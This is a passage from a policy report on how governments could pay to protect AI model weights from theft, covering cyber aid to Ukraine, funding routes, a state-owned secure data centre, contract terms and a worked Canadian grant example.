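A government worried about a foreign AI developer could copy this method and finance a takeover by a domestic one. It would get control of the weights as well as better protection for them. But the purchase would remove a competitor, and a host government that saw the developer as a national champion would probably block it.

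### Western cyber aid to Ukraine

In Ukraine, donors paid to protect foreign companies and public services without buying them.

| Donor | Help | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| United States (USAID) | Four-year programme from May 2020 for critical infrastructure, training and the security industry | $38 million |
| United States (USAID) | Later award for energy, telecoms and data storage | Up to $60 million |
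| Britain | First package after the Russian invasion of February 2022 | £6.35 million |
| Britain and allies | Two-year expansion | Up to £25 million |

The first American programme focused particularly on energy companies (USAID, 2023). The US State Department's *U.S. Support for Connectivity and Cybersecurity in Ukraine* (2022) reports more than $40 million in cyber aid since 2017, but that total includes the $38 million. InVenture's *USAID announces up to $60 million to bolster Ukraine's cybersecurity* gives $60 million as a ceiling. Britain's £25 million was also a ceiling, since £16 million was British money and up to £9 million depended on allies, according to The Defence Space.

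The American programme also aimed to strengthen Ukrainian security firms that competed with American ones. It helped them find capital and customers abroad, and USAID's *Mentor Protege Program* (2022) sought international companies to train them. The Ukrainian firms were too small to pose much threat to their American rivals, and the mentors could hope for business in Ukraine. A donor would find it harder to give such help to a foreign AI developer that competes directly with the donor's own developers.

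Some of the money went to organisations in the donor country. Cybil Portal's *USAID Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure in Ukraine Activity* names the American contractor DAI as the programme's manager, and its partners included Florida International University and Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, an American maker of power-grid equipment. According to UK government announcements, commercial security companies also did much of the work in Britain's programme. This may help explain why such aid is politically easier than paying a foreign company directly.

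There is little evidence of what this assistance achieved. DAI's *Ukraine—US Cybersecurity Activity in Ukraine* reports that grants supported six new security products, that Ukrainian companies had put two of them to use, and that the programme set up two laboratories to train infrastructure operators. These figures count activities and don't show how many attacks failed. Britain says its help kept Russian attackers out of vital networks, which is plausible, but Britain is assessing its own programme. It also kept that programme secret until November 2022 to protect the work. If a government kept its help to an AI developer secret in the same way, competitors would find it hard to object.

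### Why donors choose allies

Ukraine was a friendly country under attack by a state that the donors also feared. Protecting its power grid didn't give Ukraine anything the donors might regret, and Ukrainian officials wanted the help. Donors have the same reasons to help an AI developer in an allied country. Its government is more likely to admit foreign specialists and keep intelligence secret, and the donor worries less about the model's strategic value. The EU Cybersecurity Reserve's rules for non-EU countries include a similar preference.

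The need for help probably follows a different pattern. Developers in the closest allied countries probably already have better access to capable intelligence services and private testers. The developer with the weakest defences may be a start-up that cannot afford better ones, or one whose government has few cyber specialists and poor relations with every likely donor. If the foreign developer in the five-developer example faced a 50 percent risk of theft instead of 5 percent, the chance of at least one theft would be 51 percent even with the other four fully protected, at 0.5 percent each. Almost all of that risk would come from the developer that donors were least inclined to help.

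The United States made an exception for Russia, a former enemy that was short of money. A Chinese AI developer with a dangerous model would be a harder case, because it could probably pay for its own defences and Beijing would be unlikely to let American specialists near the weights. The fungibility objection that some members of Congress raised about Russia would also be much stronger against paying to protect a direct competitor of American companies.

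## Who should receive the money, and on what conditions

A donor can try to protect a developer's weights without paying the developer. It can lend experts, pay a chip maker, build its own data centre or fund the host government. A government can also pass a law that makes developers pay for security themselves. The choice of recipient matters as much as the sum, because the recipient usually controls what the money buys.

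### Six routes

| Route | Who controls the asset | Protection added | Legal exposure | Consents needed | Effect on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash or tax relief | Developer | Little, unless it rewards only spending above a baseline | High for an EU grant to one company; lower for tax relief open to all | Developer; site owner for building work | Strengthens the recipient |
| Services in kind | Developer keeps the weights; state keeps its methods | High where no company sells the service | Low for warnings and vetting; uncertain for test attacks | Developer; host government if officials visit | Small if every developer can ask |
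| Payment to suppliers for shared tools | Supplier, or everyone if the donor publishes the design | Possibly high, but years away | Aid to the supplier, of a kind the European Commission can approve | Supplier; perhaps export licences later | Small; may lower prices for all |
| Government-owned data centre | State owns the site; developer owns the weights | Potentially the highest, but not for models on public sale | Low if tenants pay a market rent | Developer; host government if abroad | Favours tenants |
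| Payment to the host government | Host government | Uncertain, since host and developer can both cut their own spending | Host's own subsidy law | Host first, then each developer | Host may favour its national champion |
| Mandate paid for by developers | Developer | High for what money can buy; none for what only a state can supply | None if developers pay directly | A new law, but no developer's agreement | Equal rules, but a heavier burden on small developers |

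Cash lets developers, who know their own networks, spend the money where a thief could most easily get in, an advantage not shown in the table. Tax relief suits AI developers less well because a company that spends everything on growth may have no taxable profit. A government can pay out unused relief in cash, but that is effectively a grant.

Even OpenAI, a leading developer, accepts that only the state can provide some services. Its *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists classified intelligence, security expertise and secure computing. Officials can also help decide which weights most need protection. CSET's *Beyond corporate promises* recommends that the US government continue to use classified data to test models for chemical and biological risks. A funder could use the results to decide which developers get the most expensive defences.

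*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's 2025 proposal published by IFP, suggests several ways to support suppliers. Agencies could license their tamper-resistant designs to industry, although the US government has so far kept some of them to itself. They could also run laboratories that attack AI hardware to find its faults, and pay for research until a component works in realistic conditions. To get from a working component to a product on sale, a donor could promise to buy a fixed number of secure chips, paying only if they pass a test.

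Paying the host government makes sense where the host lacks money or expertise, as in Ukraine. In a rich country, much of the money could go to protection that would have been funded anyway. If the host uses half of the payment to replace its own spending, and the developer does the same with what it receives, only 25 cents of each euro buys extra protection.

A mandate avoids that problem, but a donor can't pass laws in another country. RAND describes four ways to get developers to comply with security rules. The government could enforce standards for high-risk developers, approve developers for federal use, leave certification to an industry consortium, or rely on self-regulation with government help. Only the first would bind a developer that doesn't want federal customers. In the United States, it would probably need an act of Congress. The June 2026 executive order on AI, *Promoting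 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), expressly doesn't authorise compulsory licences for new models.

Developers could also pay through a levy, much as British nuclear operators pay for their armed police. Suppose a state team that runs test attacks costs $70 million a year and serves two developers, one with annual revenue of $68 billion and the other with $2 billion. If they split the bill equally, each pays $35 million, which is 1.75 percent of the smaller company's revenue. With a levy of 0.1 percent of revenue, they would pay $68 million and $2 million. This removes much of the disadvantage that small developers face under a mandate. But under EU law, money from a compulsory levy generally counts as state resources if the state controls it, so a government still couldn't freely give it all to one company.

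### A government-owned data centre

Nevo argues that no existing facility can both make full use of a leading AI system and defend it against a top state's priority operations, and proposes that the US government build such a facility in stages.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Defense and Energy Departments would begin with a feasibility study. They would look for government and commercial buildings worth converting, write detailed construction requirements, and work out what legal powers the project needs and who should run the site.

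The Defense or Energy Department would then fund small prototypes that run finished models but don't train new ones. Running one copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so engineers could test SL5 equipment and train staff before anyone paid for a full site. The prototypes would also do sensitive work for government clients. If a developer discovered after training that its model was too dangerous for an ordinary data centre, it could move the weights to a prototype, though that would be too late to stop a thief who had copied them during training.

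If the prototypes worked, the Defense or Energy Department would lead the construction of full-scale SL5 data centres, which Nevo expects to cost tens of billions of dollars. The Defense Department would provide physical security, intelligence agencies would look for spies, and only vetted people who were needed on site could enter. The government would own the buildings and run them through partnerships with private organisations, as it does at the Energy Department's national laboratories.

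Gekker and colleagues favour the same laboratories, but their support isn't independent, because Sella Nevo is a senior author of their paper too.

At nearly all of the national laboratories, the government owns the site and a university, company or non-profit runs it under contract. This arrangement is called a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC). The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes an FFRDC for testing AI models rather than guarding them, and describes the form's strengths and weaknesses. An FFRDC can avoid federal hiring rules, which matters because new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay limit for most government workers. Recent centres took about 12 to 18 months to set up, not counting any construction on this scale.

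Experts on FFRDCs advise the sponsoring agency to set the goals and leave the methods to the laboratory. This would be difficult at an SL5 site, because much of security consists of prescribed methods. The Energy Department faced complaints of micromanagement after it tightened its oversight. Critics also say that some centres have drifted from their original missions. Such drift would seriously worry a developer if a building meant to protect its weights gradually became a place where officials adapted them.

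The government can also provide land and let companies build on it. The Department of Energy's *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* lists places where private companies might build AI data centres, and the department asked industry about designs, power and lease terms. Building on federal land doesn't by itself make a data centre secure, but it might make it easier to add government guards later.

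Private companies already run computers for secret government work. The NNSA set up a cloud for classified nuclear information with Amazon Web Services (NNSA, 2026). *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) describes a similar plan by a cloud company and a defence contractor to work inside data centres accredited for sensitive intelligence. Both arrangements suggest that the state doesn't have to own and run everything itself, though neither is evidence of SL5 protection. They also mean that a state-owned site would probably still depend on private suppliers.

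### What the state gains from a shared site

Several developers can share one site's guards, shielding and penetration testers. A shared site may also help with international agreements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that inspectors could more easily monitor how a model is used if its weights stayed in a few known places. Inspectors would also have to verify that insiders couldn't carry out a copy, and an American intelligence agency might not let foreigners check this.

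In the earlier example, securing five developers separately, each with a 0.5 percent annual risk of theft, left a 2.5 percent chance of at least one theft a year. Moving all five models into one building with the same 0.5 percent risk reduces that chance to 0.5 percent, but a successful thief takes all five. The expected number of stolen models is 0.025 a year in both cases. A thief gains little from a second model of similar ability, so the shared building looks safer. That advantage disappears if having five models in one place attracts enough extra attacks to raise the building's risk fivefold.

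The state would also gain power over its tenants. A developer would still own its weights, but officials would control physical access, the power supply and probably the network. Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, that the administration was already dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

In early 2026, Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon over the terms on which it supplied its models. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that such a conflict doesn't arise when the government controls the weights. A general may see this as an advantage, but the developer loses the power to refuse. A lease could protect the developer by letting it remove its weights at short notice and forbidding officials to run the model without its consent. The developer would still have a weak bargaining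 position if it had nowhere equally secure to move the weights.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines the extreme case, in which the US government brings the development of human-level AI into a single project it directly controls. It suggests the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel some private production, might provide the legal authority. Belfield is more sceptical, because the Act mainly makes companies fill government orders before others. He also thinks nationalisation is very unlikely, since paying the market price would cost trillions of dollars. But whatever the law allowed, a takeover would be much easier in practice if the government already housed the leading models.

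### An allied partnership under American guard

Belfield proposes that the United States, its allies and leading AI companies train the most advanced models together. The allies could include Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. He compares the project with the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with several allies and Lockheed Martin. The partners would jointly buy the next generation of chips and build a very large computing cluster in the United States. The American national security community would run the cluster's physical, computer and personnel security.

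To support the idea, Belfield ranks a private project, a national project and the allied one on seven qualities.

| Quality | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Secure | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Safe | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Avoids a harmful race | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Peaceful | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Hard to misuse | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Feasible | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |

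These rankings are one researcher's judgement, and they don't show how large the differences are. The allied project comes second on security because more partners mean more possible spies. Belfield mentions Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who spied for the Soviet Union while working on the American atomic bomb project.

Allies would share the cost and gain some access to the models, but the United States would probably make the decisions after consulting them. An ally that disagreed could leave and take its money, but the weights would stay in America. The partnership could instead send copies of the weights to licensed organisations in each member country. That would give allies more independence, but every copy would need the same protection.

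If the pilot went well, Belfield would bring the remaining private and national projects into the partnership, and chip makers might eventually sell their best chips only to it. This would reduce the competitive pressure to neglect security. It would also give Americans most of the power to decide who may train the most advanced models. Belfield warns that secrecy can also protect mistakes from criticism, as when American officials wrongly feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and missiles during the Cold War. He recommends strong protection for whistleblowers and oversight by Congress and the courts.

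The proposal is attractive to an ally that can't afford to train such models alone. But a donor that only wants to prevent theft doesn't need a joint training programme, and joining one would mean years of negotiation about much larger questions.

### Terms for the contract

Whichever route a donor chooses, its contract can prevent some of the failures of earlier programmes.

| Term | What the parties agree | Fault it corrects |
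|---|---|---|
| Verified spending baseline | The recipient keeps up its own security spending, and an auditor checks | Public money replaces private money |
| Open eligibility | The donor publishes its criteria, and any developer that meets them may apply | The donor favours a national champion |
| Independent audit | Outsiders test the defences before the donor pays | Donor or recipient marks its own work |
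| Repayment on breach or sale | The recipient repays after a breach; on a sale, it repays part or the buyer takes over its duties | Owners keep the subsidy after the protection has gone |
| Funded maintenance | The budget covers upkeep, and the duty to carry it out is binding | Defences decay after installation |
| Limits on what the donor learns | The donor may use its findings only to protect the weights | Assistance becomes a cover for spying or control |
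| End date | Payments stop on a fixed date unless a new review supports renewal | Temporary help becomes a permanent subsidy |

The American government's new programme for testing AI models has neither open eligibility nor independent audit. The NSA's director sets the classified threshold at which a model qualifies and decides which models meet it. The government chooses "trusted partners" for early access without published criteria. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that existing federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) serve as outside assessors, since they don't depend on developers for money, and that NIST publish the criteria for partners. A security fund should follow the same advice, because if the NSA set the test, carried it out and decided who got paid, nobody else could catch its mistakes.

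Gekker and colleagues suggest that a joint board of government and industry could oversee the audits. The leading developers shouldn't control such a board, because they would have an interest in keeping newcomers out.

The donor also can't judge its success by whether anyone steals the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft, as distinct from leaks, as of December 2025. A developer with a 5 percent annual risk of theft has a 77 percent chance of going five years without one. A test attack gives the donor much better evidence.

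A contract can limit what the funding government learns, but such limits are hard to enforce. Under the June 2026 order, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release to other trusted partners, subject to rules on confidentiality, use and disclosure. But the order creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court, so a security contract needs its own penalties for breaches. The contract should also set out what happens when the government's security testers find an unknown flaw in widely used software, because the developer will want the flaw repaired, while an intelligence agency may prefer to keep it secret for its own operations.

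If a developer must repay all the funding after any breach of contract, it may hide small failures from the auditor. A better contract would give the developer time to fix such failures and require full repayment only for serious breaches, such as moving the weights to an unprotected site.

An end date seems to conflict with the advice of Gekker and colleagues, who want commitments that survive elections and cite public-private contracts that often run for more than twenty years. A contract that long is reasonable for a building, but for chips and software it would tie public money to equipment that soon becomes obsolete. A donor could guarantee its payments for five years and then require a new application, so the developer can plan but has no claim to permanent support.

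### A €100 million offer

Suppose Canada offers €100 million over five years to a fictional Dutch developer with annual revenue of €600 million. The developer keeps its model weights in a hall it rents from a Dutch data-centre company. Its model is good at breaking into computer networks, and Canada fears that a thief would use a copy against Canadian targets.

Canada's budget is far too small for a full SL5 site, so it first decides to aim for moving the developer from SL3 to SL4. It publishes its criteria in case other developers qualify, and asks the developer to promise not to publish the weights during the contract.

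Next, an auditor establishes the baseline, finding that the developer spends €46 million a year on security. In the spending model used earlier, this is the developer's private optimum if p0 is 0.5, k is €20 million and its own loss from a theft is €400 million. The resulting risk of theft is 5 percent a year. Canada's €20 million a year would reduce that risk to 1.8 percent, provided the developer kept up its own spending. Without that condition, the developer could cut its spending to €26 million and leave the risk at 5 percent.

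If a theft would cost outsiders €10 billion, the grant reduces their expected loss by about €316 million a year. Canada breaks even if a little over 6 percent of that loss would fall on Canadians. The contract sets the developer's baseline spending at 7.7 percent of revenue, so it rises as the company grows. If revenue rises to €900 million, the developer must spend about €69 million of its own money.

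Canada's lawyers then look at subsidy law. The EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation applies to the grant, although EU state aid rules don't, because the money is Canadian. At €60 million over three years, the grant is far above the €4 million threshold below which a subsidy is unlikely to cause concern. The baseline and separate accounts would help show that the developer can't spend the grant on winning European customers. Sending the money through the Dutch government would be worse, because it would probably become Dutch state resources and need approval as state aid.

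Before signing, Canada needs the developer and the data centre's owner to agree, and needs any Dutch permits for the building work. The developer's investors will want to read the repayment clause. Given the experience at Mayak, Canada should settle all of this before it spends much.

Of the €20 million provided each year, €14 million is for equipment and building work, €4 million for upkeep and €2 million for tests. Canada and the developer agree on a private tester, who attacks the new defences. The tester gives the details only to the developer and tells Canada whether the defences passed. Canada pays for the equipment once they pass. If they fail, the developer has six months to fix them.

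Suppose an American company buys the developer after three years, when Canada has paid €42 million for equipment. If the contract writes off a fifth of the equipment's purchase price each year, starting the year after purchase, €33.6 million is left to repay. The buyer could take over the contract instead, but Canada may reasonably prefer the money to subsidising an American company. The grant also complicates the sale. The Canadian contributions exceed €50 million, so if the developer's European revenue exceeds €500 million, as it may, the companies would have to notify the European Commission of the foreign subsidies before completing the deal.

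If nobody buys the developer, the payments stop after five years. The developer's reasons for buying security will not have changed, so it will probably let its spending fall back, and the risk will rise again as the equipment ages. Canada should therefore ask the Dutch government at the start to make SL4 compulsory by the time the payments end. The grant would then pay for an early start on security that the developer must later fund itself.

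### If the money buys services or a building

The same €100 million would need a different plan if Canada sent experts or built a small secure site for several developers.

| Step | Cash | Services in kind | Shared facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Canada provides | Equipment, upkeep and tests | Warnings, vetting and test attacks | A small site for running models |
| Spending baseline | Essential | Needed only for help the developer could have bought | Needed if the rent is below the market price |
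| Subsidy law | Foreign Subsidies Regulation | The same, but the help is hard to value | Little risk at a market rent |
| Main extra consent | Investors | Dutch government, for Canadian officials | Dutch government, for the site or for moving weights abroad |
| Breach or sale | Developer repays | Canada stops the service | Tenant leaves and Canada keeps the building |
| What Canada learns | Whether the defences passed | Where the defences are weak | Who enters, and how the tenants use the site |
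| End date | Developer takes over the upkeep | Protection fades quickly | Another body must run the site, or it closes |

If the money were spent on services, €20 million a year could pay for 80 specialists at €250,000 each, who could also share their warnings with other developers. If the Dutch government objected to Canadian officers working inside the company, Canada could pass its intelligence to the Dutch security service and let Dutch officers deal with the developer. This arrangement would be easier to defend as a public task under EU law, but Canada would have less control over the result.

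A shared, air-gapped building would change the plan's purpose to protecting the developer's next model before release, or one too dangerous to sell. The model Canada is worried about is on sale, so it can't run at an air-gapped site and would stay in the rented hall with its old protection. If Canada wants to protect that model, it should spend the money on the hall.
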